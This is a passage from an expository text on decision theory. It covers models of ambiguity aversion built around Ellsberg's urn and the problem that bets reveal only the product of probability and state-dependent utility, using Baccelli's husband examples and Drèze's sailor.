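| Black | b | 0, when b = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3, when b = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who follows this rule makes Hana's choices. They judge a bet on black as if there were no black balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" as if there were no yellow ones. The probability used to value a bet therefore varies with the bet, contrary to the invariance claim, but the set of probabilities stays the same.

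The rule is extremely cautious when b can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, because a bet on black is then worth nothing. It is less cautious when the range is narrower. If b is between 1/4 and 5/12, a bet on black is worth 1/4 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 7/12, and the person still makes Hana's choices.

Karni and colleagues describe two of the axioms behind the theory. *Certainty independence* restricts the independence axiom to mixtures with a constant act. Such an act has the same expected utility under every probability, so mixing it in cannot change which probability is worst. Under *uncertainty aversion*, if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

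A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 under the full range. But if a fair coin decides which one Hana gets, her chance of winning is 0.5 × b + 0.5 × (2/3 − b) = 1/3, whatever b is. The mixture is better than either bet alone because the coin removes the ambiguity.

In 1961 Howard Raiffa, a statistician at Harvard, used a coin toss to argue that Hana's choices were unreasonable. Under his first plan, she gets the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under his second plan, she gets the bet on black for heads and the bet on "red or yellow" for tails. She prefers the first plan's bet for both heads and tails, so it seems she should prefer the first plan. But whichever ball comes out, exactly one side of the coin wins under each plan, so both plans give her an even chance of winning $100.

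Raiffa assumes that a plan made of better bets must be better, which is the independence axiom again. Under maxmin, a bet on black and a bet on "red or yellow" are bad in opposite circumstances, so combining them protects Hana. She can therefore be indifferent between the two plans while preferring each bet in the first to its counterpart in the second. Whether this answers Raiffa depends on whether it is reasonable to value a bet for how well it offsets another bet that she might have got instead. The same disagreement arose over whether outcomes that exclude each other can interact.

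### Weights that do not add up

Schmeidler had already weakened the theory in another way, in a paper he drafted in 1982 and published in 1989. In his example, one coin has landed heads in about half of many tosses, and another has never been tested. Someone might judge heads and tails equally likely for both coins but prefer to bet on the tested one. Expected utility theory gives both bets the same value.

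Schmeidler's theory replaces the probability with a *capacity*, a function ν that assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never less to an event than to a part of it. Unlike probabilities, the weights on an event's separate parts need not add up to the weight on the event. In Ellsberg's urn, the weight could be 1/3 for red and 0 each for black and yellow, but 2/3 for "black or yellow". The 2/3 difference between the weight on "black or yellow" and the sum of the weights on black and yellow measures the ambiguity.

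We value an act with Buchak's formula, but weight each improvement by the capacity of the event that brings at least that improvement. Economists call this *Choquet expected utility*, after the French mathematician who developed this kind of integral. Gail's weights are a special case, in which ν is a function r of one ordinary probability. If "red or yellow" has weight 1/3, the urn's four bets get the same values as in the maxmin table, because each event's weight is then its lowest probability in the set.

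The capacity does not separate belief from attitude. Someone might give black a weight of 0 because they are sure that there are no black balls, or because they refuse to rely on there being any. The weight on "red or yellow" distinguishes the two cases. The first person gives this event a weight of 1 because they think there must be 60 yellow balls, while the second gives it 1/3. But we still do not know how much of the second person's low weight reflects ignorance and how much reflects caution.

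### Separating ambiguity from attitude to it

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005 to keep these things apart. The person has a utility u for prizes, a probability μ(p) for each possible composition p of the urn, and a rising function φ that represents their attitude to ambiguity:

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(expected utility of f if p is the true composition)

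Suppose φ is the square root, and Hana thinks the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. A bet on black has an expected utility of 2/3 if they are black and 0 if they are yellow, so its value is 0.5 × √(2/3) + 0.5 × √0 ≈ 0.41. Squaring this gives 1/6, so she finds the bet as good as a known 1/6 chance of winning. In the same way, a bet on "red or yellow" is as good as a known chance of about 0.62. The bets on red and on "black or yellow" have known chances of 1/3 and 2/3, so she prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which are Ellsberg's choices.

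If φ were a straight line, she would average over the compositions, arrive at a probability of 1/3 for each colour, and maximise expected utility. The more sharply φ bends, the more she dislikes bets whose chances depend on the composition. The model therefore appears to restore the separation in a new form, where μ represents the ambiguity she perceives and φ represents her attitude to it.

Hana's valuation of this one bet can't tell us how much ambiguity she perceives and how much she dislikes it. Suppose Ivan thinks that there are either 4 or 56 black balls, with equal probability, and that his φ is the logarithm, which bends more sharply than the square root. Like Hana, he finds a bet on black about as good as a known 1/6 chance, even though she perceives more ambiguity and he dislikes it more. More bets can help tell them apart. Ivan finds a bet on "red or yellow" as good as a known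 chance of 0.60, a little below Hana's 0.62.

With the maxmin model, more bets on the urn may not help separate a person's beliefs from their caution. Ellsberg's own rule valued an act at a weighted average of its expected utility under the person's best guess and its lowest expected utility. Suppose Jill considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 possible, has a best guess of 30, and gives half the weight to her best guess and half to the worst case. Karl considers only 15 to 45 black balls possible and looks only at the worst case. A bet on black is worth 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/6 to Jill and 15/90 = 1/6 to Karl. If they have the same utilities for prizes, their values agree for every act that depends on the colour of the ball, so no choice among such acts can show whether someone has Jill's wide range and moderate caution or Karl's narrow range and complete caution.

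We can learn more by offering Hana bets on the urn's composition as well as on the colour of the ball drawn. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) builds on a 2022 result by Tommaso Denti and Luciano Pomatto, who showed how to recover the smooth model's components from choices when the true state reveals which probability model was correct. The colour of one ball does not reveal this, because a red ball could come from any composition. If we count the balls in the urn afterwards, the full state includes the composition, and we can see how Hana bets on it.

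Ozbek asks what happens when people's response to ambiguity changes as they become better off. In a 2019 experiment, Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido found substantial evidence that people then dislike ambiguity less. They might perceive less ambiguity, mind the same amount less, or both. Ozbek lets both perceived ambiguity (μ) and attitude to it (φ) vary with how good an act is for the person overall, and proves that under certain conditions choices identify the perceived ambiguity at each level. Attitude is harder to identify, because different functions φ may fit at different levels even though nothing in the person's behaviour shows that their attitude has changed. Ozbek therefore adds conditions under which one φ fits every level.

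These results don't cover people who are neutral towards ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, only the average probability affects choice, so someone who perceives a lot of ambiguity acts just like someone who perceives none. Separating perception from attitude requires a richer set of bets and more assumptions than Savage needed, and it is possible only for people who aren't neutral towards ambiguity.

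### Must a rational belief be a single number?

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that Hana need not be making a mistake. If she were, these models would be of limited interest to Savage's defenders. They imagine that you see a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and have no idea whether these are enzymes, grammatical structures or something in algebra. You could say the probability that all cydophines are abordites is 50%, but you would also need probabilities that all abordites are cydophines and that nothing is both, and it is unclear why any of these should be 50%. Any probabilities you chose would be arbitrary, even if they were consistent.

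Gilboa and colleagues think that rational beliefs need justification as well as consistency. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless, and stays certain whatever the evidence, can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Suppose a government must decide whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree. A 90% probability that the country is building them would favour war, and a 20% probability would favour peace. It would be hard to defend going to war if somebody had chosen the 90% figure only to satisfy the axioms.

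Bayesians reply, as Pawitan and Lee explain, that anyone who accepts Savage's axioms must treat all uncertainty as ordinary probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley challenged critics to say which axiom they reject. Gilboa and colleagues offer two candidates. The first is completeness, the part of P1 that requires a preference between any two acts. If the government rejects completeness, it can keep to a default, such as peace, unless it has good reason to change. The second is the sure-thing principle, which the government gives up if it judges each option by its worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither solution is perfectly rational, and say that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

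The Dutch book argument does not establish that a single probability lies behind each choice. Zappia describes how the statistician Cedric Smith extended de Finetti's betting method to people without exact probabilities. Smith's bettor will stake 2 to win 1 on sun, and will stake 1 to win 4 on rain. The first bet is acceptable if the probability of sun is at least 2/3, and the second if it is at most 4/5. No combination of these bets guarantees him a loss, because at any probability between 2/3 and 4/5 neither bet has an expected loss. De Finetti obtained a single number only by assuming that the bettor would take either side of a bet at the same odds. In 1964 Savage told de Finetti that their claim that people without a prior expose themselves to needless loss seemed "somewhat exaggerated".

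Savage made a better objection to ranges of probability when he wrote to de Finetti that upper and lower probabilities, if taken seriously, "at least double the vagueness" they were supposed to reduce. The rules of Ellsberg's urn set the limits at 0 and 2/3, but nothing sets them for the war, so a government that cannot justify 90% may find it just as hard to justify a range from 20% to 90%. Gilboa and colleagues' complaint about arbitrary numbers applies to the ends of the range too, although someone who gives a wide range at least claims less.

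A Bayesian can also represent how firm a belief is while still using a single probability. Suppose Hana thinks that every composition of the unknown 100-ball urn is equally likely. Her probability of red is 0.5, the same as for the urn known to have 50 red balls. But if she draws a red ball and puts it back, her probability that the next ball will be red rises to 0.67 for the unknown urn and stays at 0.5 for the known one. Not knowing the composition affects how much she learns from a draw, and so how much she should pay to see one before she bets.

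Bayesians and Ellsberg disagree about whether knowing little about an urn should affect what a bettor pays for a single bet on it, with no chance to learn more. Bayesians think it should not, because her probability of 0.5 already reflects everything she knows about the urn. Ellsberg thought she could reasonably be reluctant to bet because she knows so little.

Some theorists have tried to explain Ellsberg's choices by changing the utility instead of the probability. If Hana suspects that someone has rigged the unknown urn, losing on it may feel worse than losing on the known one, even if she thinks both losses equally likely. Getting $0 from the unknown urn would then have a lower utility than getting $0 from the known one. The maxmin, Choquet and smooth models all assume instead that a prize is worth the same in every state.

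## Do bets reveal beliefs when a prize is worth more in one state than in another?

Savage's theory also assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. Robert Aumann had relied on this assumption in his theorem with Anscombe, but he questioned it in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (printed in 1987). He described a man whose wife is gravely ill and must have a dangerous operation. The man might enjoy money much less if she died, which would affect how he bets on the operation, whatever he thinks of her chances.

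*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops the example. The operation will either cure Mrs Smith or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife wants his opinion before she agrees to it. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes by offering him bets. If she lives, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to him. Baccelli considers four ways he might value money if she dies.

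| Husband | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | no consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | she is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | she lives with probability 2/3 |

### Husbands who break the postulates

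The cautious husband would take fewer risks with money if he lost his wife's support. Suppose we also draw one of five numbered tickets at random, so that "she lives and we draw ticket 1" has a probability of 0.1. A $100 bet on this event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and a $100 bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he prefers the first. If the prize is $9, the bets are worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, so he prefers to bet on her death. His choice of event depends on the prize, which violates P4, as did the choice of Eli, who wanted to hire a boat in dry weather.

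Baccelli argues that this is no sign of irrationality, because P4 requires a person to have the same attitude to risk in every state, and a bereavement could reasonably change that attitude. De Finetti's betting method worked for people who value every dollar equally. Savage extended it to people with any attitude to risk, as long as the attitude is the same in every state.

The ascetic husband would give up worldly things if his wife died, and extra money would then be a burden. He gives her death a probability of 1/3, and a dollar is worth 1 to him if she lives and −1 if she dies. He still wants more money overall, because a dollar in both states is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But a $100 bet on her death is worth about −33 to him, while a bet on an impossible event is worth 0. By Savage's definition of "more likely", he therefore thinks the impossible event more likely than her death. He violates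 P3 but satisfies P4, because the size of the prize never affects which event he prefers to bet on. His case shows that P4 does not imply P3, although Wakker and Zank's terms, "ordinal state independence" for P3 and "cardinal state independence" for P4, suggest that it does.

In both cases the observer at least has a warning, since the bets do not fit any single probability.

### Husbands who leave no trace

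Nothing would matter to the devastated husband if his wife died. He is therefore indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what he gets if she dies. This makes her death a null event in Savage's sense, and Savage's theorem gives it a probability of zero, even though the husband thinks she has an even chance of dying. Baccelli distinguishes *cognitively* null events, which a person thinks will not happen, from *conatively* null events, in which the person does not care what they get. Savage treated all null events as the first kind, but both kinds lead to the same choices.

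The downhearted husband gives his wife an even chance of living, and if she died he would enjoy everything half as much. A $100 bet on her survival is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a $100 bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He satisfies all of Savage's postulates. He bets exactly as a man would who valued money equally in both states and gave her a two-in-three chance of living, since that man would value the bets at 66.7 and 33.3, also a ratio of two to one. If Mrs Smith relied on the decision theorist's report, she would think her husband considerably more optimistic than he is.

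### A proof in two lines

Every person who satisfies Savage's postulates has a double of this kind. Let p and u be the probability and utility in Savage's theorem, and let q be any other probability that is positive wherever p is. For each state s, define a new utility v_s(x) = (p(s)/q(s)) × u(x). To keep the sums simple, suppose that there are finitely many states. Then for every act f:

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × (p(s)/q(s)) × u(f(s))

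= Σ q(s) × v_s(f(s))

We multiplied each state's probability by its own factor and divided the utilities in that state by the same factor. The first sum and the last therefore give every act the same value and imply the same choices.

Dana's bets on the weather satisfied P4, but they fit more than one account of her beliefs. A $100 prize adds 6 to the value of a bet if she receives it in rain and 4 if she receives it in dry weather, while a $200 prize adds 9 and 6. We explained these numbers with a 0.6 probability of rain and utilities of 10 and 15 in both states. We could equally say that she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely but values money more in rain, perhaps because she would spend it on taxis. The two prizes would then have utilities of 12 and 18 in rain and 8 and 12 in dry weather, and multiplying each utility by 0.5 gives the same numbers as before.

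As Baccelli explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021), this does not refute Savage's uniqueness clause, which applies only if utility is the same function in every state. The postulates do not require that, because P3 and P4 constrain only the order of the prizes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number changes neither. Stricter versions of these axioms could not help, because the two descriptions imply the same choices among acts, so any condition on those choices fits both or neither.

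We can even attribute the same beliefs to everyone. If there are ten states and none is null, we can set q to 1/10 for each state and adjust the utilities to match. We can then describe two people who bet very differently as sharing a prior and differing only in how much they value prizes in each state.

If p gives a state a probability of zero, the formula gives every prize in that state a utility of zero. We can then raise the state's probability to any number below 1 without affecting choices, as in the devastated husband's case. So we can't even tell from a person's choices exactly which states they consider possible. We can infer only that a state has a positive probability if it affects those choices.

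### From one half to one third

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) applies the proof to the simplest measurement of belief. Suppose someone is indifferent between two gambles, whatever the prizes x and y are. The first gives x if an event E occurs and y if it does not, and the second swaps the prizes. The usual explanation is that the person assigns E a probability of 1/2, so both gambles have an expected utility of (u(x) + u(y)) / 2.

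But E could have a probability of 1/3 if every prize is worth twice as much when E occurs:

1/3 × u(x) + 2/3 × ½u(y) = 1/3 × u(y) + 2/3 × ½u(x)

Each side equals (u(x) + u(y)) / 3, which is two thirds of the earlier value, so nothing changes in the person's choices.

Ramsey used the same indifference to find a probability of one half, and his requirement that the proposition be ethically neutral rules out the second explanation. But Baccelli points out that an observer cannot infer neutrality from the person's indifference between the gambles, because someone with a probability of 1/3 could be indifferent too. An observer who stipulates neutrality is assuming that the problem does not arise.

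### Dollars and yen

In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in which the prizes are ordinary money. Its three states have different exchange rates. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first, 125 in the second and 150 in the third.

Suppose Lena is indifferent between getting a dollar in any one of the three states, and values each further dollar as much as the last. Using Savage's method with dollar prizes, we find that she gives each state a probability of 1/3.

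Now we offer prizes in yen. Lena can change money at the going rate, so 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third are all as good to her as a dollar there. A single yen is therefore worth the following amounts, if a dollar in every state is worth 1:

- first state: 1/3 × 1/100 = 0.003333
- second state: 1/3 × 1/125 = 0.002667
- third state: 1/3 × 1/150 = 0.002222

The three amounts total 0.008222, the value of getting one yen whatever the exchange rate. Savage's method treats one yen as a constant prize, so it attributes the differences between the amounts to Lena's beliefs. Dividing each amount by the total gives probabilities of 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

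| | 100 yen to the dollar | 125 yen to the dollar | 150 yen to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes in dollars | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Prizes in yen | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |

Lena's beliefs and preferences have not changed, and her preferences satisfy the postulates in either currency. Yet she appears to think the three exchange rates equally likely when she bets in dollars, and the first rate most likely when she bets in yen.

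We could detect a conflict by putting both currencies in one list of prizes. Lena would prefer 120 yen to a dollar in the first state, where the yen are worth $1.20, and the dollar in the third state, where the yen are worth only $0.80. This reversal violates P3. It proves that the utility of at least one of the prizes varies from state to state, but we can't infer from it whether that is the dollar, the yen, or both.

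Any choice of a standard prize relies on some knowledge of what Lena values that we did not get from her bets. Even if she lives in Chicago and buys everything there, prices in Chicago might vary with the exchange rate, and then a dollar would buy more in some states than in others. A basket of groceries would be worth more to her in a state where she is hungrier.

### How finely to describe the decision

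Savage had already met this difficulty in his discussion of small worlds, such as Jones's choice of a car. A simplified description of the choice could satisfy all the postulates and still yield a different probability from a fuller description.

Suppose Jones will holiday in the south or the north, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and we offer him prizes of one or more days with a convertible. Each day with the car is worth 10 to him in sunshine and nothing in rain. He expects sunshine on 80% of days in the south and 40% in the north. A prize of one day with the car if he goes south is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to him, and the same prize if he goes north is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.

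If we describe the prize as "a day with the convertible", Jones's bets on where he will go satisfy P3 and P4. He always prefers more days to fewer, and he prefers to bet on the south however many days we offer. Savage's method then gives the south a probability of 2/3, although Jones knows that the coin is fair. If we instead use "a sunny day with the convertible" as the prize, the method gives the south a probability of 1/2.

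A sunny day might also be worth more to Jones if he is in good health, and the southern air might be good for him. We would then have to add his health to the description, and the probability might change again. Nothing guarantees that it would stop changing at any practical level of detail. Even a complete description would not be enough by itself to identify the belief, because the two-line proof applies to complete descriptions too. We would still have to assume that a complete consequence has the same utility in every state.

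### Savage's answer to Aumann

Savage thought it reasonable to assume that a consequence has the same value in every state, provided it is described completely. He replied to Aumann as he had answered his own picnic example, by describing the prizes more fully. Mr Smith's $100 prize becomes two different consequences, "$100 and my wife is alive" and "$100 and my wife is dead". These can have different utilities without either one changing its value from one state to another.

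But Savage's theory requires every consequence to be available in every state. Suppose the possible sums are $0 and $100. Combining them with the operation's two outcomes gives four redescribed prizes, and therefore 4 × 4 = 16 acts. Only four of these are possible, because Mr Smith's wife must be alive in any prize he gets if the operation succeeds and dead in any prize he gets if it fails. None of the four constant acts is possible. The one that always yields "$100 and my wife is alive", for instance, would require her to be alive even if the operation killed her. Savage defines preferences between prizes by preferences between constant acts, so his definition would rest entirely on acts that cannot occur.

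Savage accepted this. He told Aumann that he could contemplate the wife dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health.

This strange idea has a use. Suppose we ask the downhearted husband whether he would rather have $100 if the operation succeeds or $100 if it fails, and tell him to imagine that his wife will be restored to him either way. If he can imagine this, his grief no longer affects his answer. He will be indifferent, and we can correctly conclude that he thinks success and failure equally likely. But we cannot offer him this bet, so we have only his answer about an impossible situation. That may be good enough for checking one's own opinions, but it does not help an observer infer beliefs from what people do.

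Baccelli also objects that after redescription, no real choice could show a prize's value changing from one outcome of the operation to the other, because each redescribed prize can actually occur with only one outcome. P3 and P4 were meant to be conditions a person might violate, but after redescription the cautious and ascetic husbands' real choices no longer violate them. Economists who study health insurance also have good reason to say that the same sum of money is worth more or less to a person who is ill. Philosophers tend to be sympathetic to redescription, and Baccelli suggests that this may be why they have rarely examined the problem in detail.

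### Why attitudes to risk are easier to find

This problem does not affect every choice. Suppose we offer Mr Smith a choice that applies only if his wife dies, between $30 for certain and an even chance of $100. The cautious husband values the first at √30, or about 5.5, and the second at 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he takes the $30. The downhearted husband values them at 15 and 25, so he takes the chance. Both options depend on his wife's death, so the probability of her death multiplies the value of each and cannot affect which one he prefers. The same is true of any positive constant that multiplies all his utilities in that event.

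We can therefore learn how each husband feels about risk in each state without knowing how likely he thinks the state is. Economists measure this attitude with the Arrow–Pratt index, which divides the rate at which the slope of the utility function falls by the slope itself:

I(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

If we multiply u by 3, the top and bottom of the index both triple, so the index stays the same. The order of the prizes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them also stay the same. Finding a belief is harder because we have to compare prizes in different states. That comparison depends on each state's probability multiplied by the scale of utility in that state, and we observe only the product.

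Baccelli calls this a "thought-provoking asymmetry" and concludes that choices essentially identify a person's desires, at least in non-null states, but leave their beliefs essentially unidentified. The contrast depends on what we want to know about desires. Most decision theorists are satisfied with attitudes to risk and the relative gaps between prizes within a state. But we cannot learn from Mr Smith's bets whether he would enjoy money less as a widower. A husband who expects to enjoy it half as much if his wife dies may bet exactly like one who expects no change but thinks she is likely to live.

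If we could measure the utilities independently of the bets, we could recover the probabilities. The downhearted husband's $100 bet on his wife living is worth 50, and his $100 bet on her dying is worth 25. If we knew that $100 has a utility of 100 if she lives and 50 if she dies, we could divide each bet's value by the corresponding utility and get a probability of 0.5 for each outcome. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Local Expected Utility on Hilbert Spaces*, proves a result of this kind for people who face the same choices many times and do not always choose the same option. An observer can recover the weights on different features of an act if an independent measure of utility is available, and otherwise can recover only the products of weight and utility. Statisticians use the same algebra when they combine a prior probability with a loss.

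### When is the convention harmless?

Many economists know about this problem but still use Savage's probability. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes their practice as a convention that constant acts have constant utility, and says that no choice could refute it. It attributes the convention's popularity partly to elegance, because the formula is simple and lets us talk about a person's beliefs and tastes in ordinary language.

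A further, practical defence is that the downhearted husband and his more optimistic double make all the same bets, so someone who only wants to predict those bets can use either description. Wakker and Zank go further and recommend dropping the division into probability and utility when utility may vary with the state, since only the products of the two matter for choice. Insurance economists can use utilities that depend on health because they are usually not trying to discover anyone's beliefs.

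Changing the convention changes what we say the downhearted husband believes, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes no new claim about how warm the room is. When we replace his own probability with Savage's, we stop saying that he thinks his wife's chances are even and start saying that he thinks she will probably live. If he has a definite opinion, one of these statements is false.

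That error matters when someone else intends to use the opinion. Mrs Smith might agree to the operation because of the error. In another of Baccelli's examples, someone who needs to predict a foreign election consults a local expert. The expert thinks that a certain candidate will win, but she detests him so much that money would mean nothing to her if he did. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and an observer relying on her bets would predict that he will lose. Insurers face a similar risk with rare catastrophes, where there are few statistics and they usually depend on expert opinion.

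The convention also affects theories that make assumptions about belief. Many results about how people reason about each other's knowledge assume that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities. People's bets cannot test this assumption, because we can give any group of people the same prior by adjusting their utilities, provided they satisfy Savage's postulates and have no null states.

Even predictions of behaviour can go wrong once the probabilities change. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if his harvest fails and one that pays a dollar if it succeeds. An insurer who uses the convention that a dollar is worth the same to him in both states concludes that he thinks failure has a probability of 0.5. But he actually thinks its probability is 0.2, and a dollar is worth four times as much to him after a failure, when he is short of money. Both descriptions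 fit his choice, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1.

The farmer then installs an irrigation system that halves the chance of failure. The insurer puts the new chance at 0.25 and predicts that the farmer will value a dollar after a failed harvest at 0.25 / 0.75, or a third, of a dollar after a successful one. The farmer puts the chance at 0.1, so he values it at (0.1 × 4) / 0.9, or about 0.44. The insurer will therefore underestimate what he is willing to pay for cover.

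A weather forecast doesn't have to cause this error, because we can update the products directly, as in Eli's case, without knowing the probability. But halving the chance of failure raises the chance of success by an amount that depends on the original chance of failure.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* reports a more serious consequence for insurers whose clients can influence their own risks. An insurer might describe a client's current preferences correctly but be wrong about the client's probability and utility. When new information calls for a new policy, the insurer may then offer one that the client is willing to buy but that gives the client no reason to take the precautions the insurer is counting on.

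## What evidence beyond bets could fix the belief, and is there always a fact to find?

Bets reveal only the product of probability and utility, so an observer needs separate evidence about one of the two to recover the probability. Decision theorists have proposed several kinds of evidence, but we can infer a belief from each only by making a further assumption.

### Choices with stipulated odds

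In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people what they would choose if the states had probabilities fixed by the questioner. Take the downhearted husband, who gives his wife an even chance of surviving her operation and would enjoy money half as much if she died. He is indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies, which suggests that he gives her a two-in-three chance. We now ask him to imagine that the operation has exactly even odds, and we offer the same two prizes. If he is still indifferent, a dollar must be worth twice as much to him if she lives. We can then return to his real bets, where p is his own probability that she lives:

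p × 2 × 50 = (1 − p) × 1 × 100

The solution is p = 1/2, which is what he believes.

This works only if he adopts the odds we give him. Suppose another man values money equally in both states but cannot stop thinking that his wife has a two-in-three chance, whatever we tell him to imagine. He would give the same answers. Baccelli notes that hypothetical choices under a single set of odds are not enough to identify a belief. The two-line proof applies to them just as to real bets.

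A stronger version, by Karni and Schmeidler, lets the stipulated odds vary. The husband compares lotteries over complete outcomes, such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded". If his preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, we can put all these outcomes on one scale, as we did with Clara's holiday prizes. Let "$0 and she is dead" be 0 and "$100 and she is alive" be 1. He might find "$0 and she is alive" as good as a 0.9999 chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and "$100 and she is dead" as good as a 0.00005 chance. The $100 then adds 0.0001 to his utility if she lives and 0.00005 if she dies. If he mixed his own opinion into the stated odds, he would generally violate the independence axiom once those odds varied. This gives us some check on whether he is using the stated odds.

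The method also helps with the devastated husband, who would not care about anything if his wife died. Even when we stipulate the probability of her death, he remains indifferent to money in that event. So we know that he disregards her death when he bets because he would not care what he got, rather than because he thinks it impossible. We still cannot use the method to find out how likely he thinks her death is.

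Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the example of dollars and yen, let people compare lotteries received in different states. We could ask Lena whether a dollar is worth the same to her at all three exchange rates. If she says it is, her bets in dollars show that she thinks the three rates equally likely.

Critics usually object that no real choice could reveal such preferences. Nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed", because his wife's survival and her death would both have to be certain. If two lotteries have the same stipulated odds, we can at least ask what he would choose if he believed those odds. But if the odds differ, Baccelli argues, he would have to hold two conflicting beliefs while choosing. This method avoids the impossible prizes in Savage's answer to Aumann, but it still relies on choices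 nobody could face, so part of the evidence must be what people say.

### People who can change the odds

Decision theorists call it moral hazard when the chooser can influence which state occurs. An archer who will win $100 for missing a target can miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet is weak evidence of how good he thinks his aim is. Theorists usually exclude such cases, but the economist Jacques Drèze realised in the 1950s that they could help separate belief from utility.

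In one of Drèze's examples, a sailor is about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores when he hears that a major storm is building. The storm could cause minor damage or break the mast. He can sail alone or take a volunteer crew, which would make dismasting less likely. To begin with, suppose the storm is certain to hit him, the crew costs nothing, and he does not care about the company. If the crew lowers the chance of dismasting by c, it changes his expected utility by:

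c × [u(minor damage) − u(dismasting)]

He is therefore indifferent about taking the crew exactly when the two outcomes are equally good. We can make them equally good with insurance. Suppose he is indifferent about the crew under each of two policies. One pays $20,000 for dismasting and nothing for minor damage, and the other pays $30,000 for dismasting and $20,000 for minor damage. The extra $10,000 after a dismasting must then add as much utility as the extra $20,000 after minor damage. If every dollar within each of these ranges adds the same utility, a dollar is worth twice as much to him after a dismasting as after minor damage.

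Once both outcomes are on one scale, we can infer his odds from his bets without knowing how much the crew reduces the risk. Suppose that if he sails alone, he is indifferent between an extra $10,000 for dismasting and an extra $5,000 for minor damage. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him in both states would infer that he gives dismasting a probability of 1/3. But money is worth twice as much to him after a dismasting, so p × 2 × 10,000 = (1 − p) × 5,000, and his probability is 0.2.

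Sometimes no payment can make two outcomes equally good, as with life insurance. Drèze's more recent version therefore requires only that a payment add the same utility in each state. If a bonus of $20,000 for minor damage and $10,000 for dismasting does this, its expected utility does not depend on the odds, so it is worth the same to the sailor with or without the crew. We can test this by letting a fair coin decide whether he takes the crew. He should be indifferent between getting the bonus only when the coin gives him a crew and getting it only when the coin sends him out alone.

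The crew cannot affect whether the storm comes, so their actions cannot help us compare the value of money after a calm crossing with its value after a storm. Drèze uses tomorrow's weather forecast instead. Suppose the weather office says that the storm is equally likely to hit the route or miss it, and that tomorrow's forecast will settle which. If the sailor is indifferent between one bonus if the storm will hit and another if it will miss, the two bonuses have the same expected utility. Together, the available actions and forecasts must provide as many independent sets of odds as there are states, which Drèze concedes is unlikely in many situations, perhaps most.

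He also has to assume that the crew does not change what money is worth to the sailor in a given state. And the method does not work for people like Mr Smith, who cannot influence the event. In 1961 Drèze accepted that we can define a person's probability for an event precisely "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". This is odd, because a bet was meant to measure someone's opinion of a world that the bet does not affect.

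### Why two probabilities can be easier to find than one

In 2019 Baccelli argued that influence over the state can be sufficient for identifying a belief, but is not necessary. His argument starts from the factors in the two-line proof, which multiply the probabilities and divide the utilities. The new probabilities must still add up to 1. For the downhearted husband, who thinks survival and death equally likely, the factors a and b must satisfy:

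0.5a + 0.5b = 1

This has many solutions. One is a = 4/3 and b = 2/3, which describes his more optimistic double.

Now suppose the sailor gives dismasting a probability of 0.2 if he sails alone and 0.1 with the crew. If the worth of money in each state does not depend on the crew, the same two factors must work in both cases:

0.2a + 0.8b = 1

0.1a + 0.9b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no other beliefs fit his choices.

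This argument needs only a probability that varies from one act to another, as it does in many theories of ambiguity. The sailor need not cause the variation. Suppose a husband follows the maxmin rule and thinks that his wife's chance of survival is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. He uses 0.4 to value acts that are better for him if she lives, and 0.6 to value acts that are better for him if she dies. The factors must then satisfy 0.4a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 1, and again the only solution is a = b = 1. His bets therefore identify his range of probabilities, even though he cannot affect the operation. With more states, his range would have to contain more independent probabilities. Baccelli shows that the same reasoning applies to Choquet expected utility.

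Choices may not reveal whether someone can influence the events they bet on. A person who can shift the odds without effort or expense will pick the most favourable odds for each bet. As Baccelli points out, an optimist with no influence, who judges each bet by its best case, would make the same choices.

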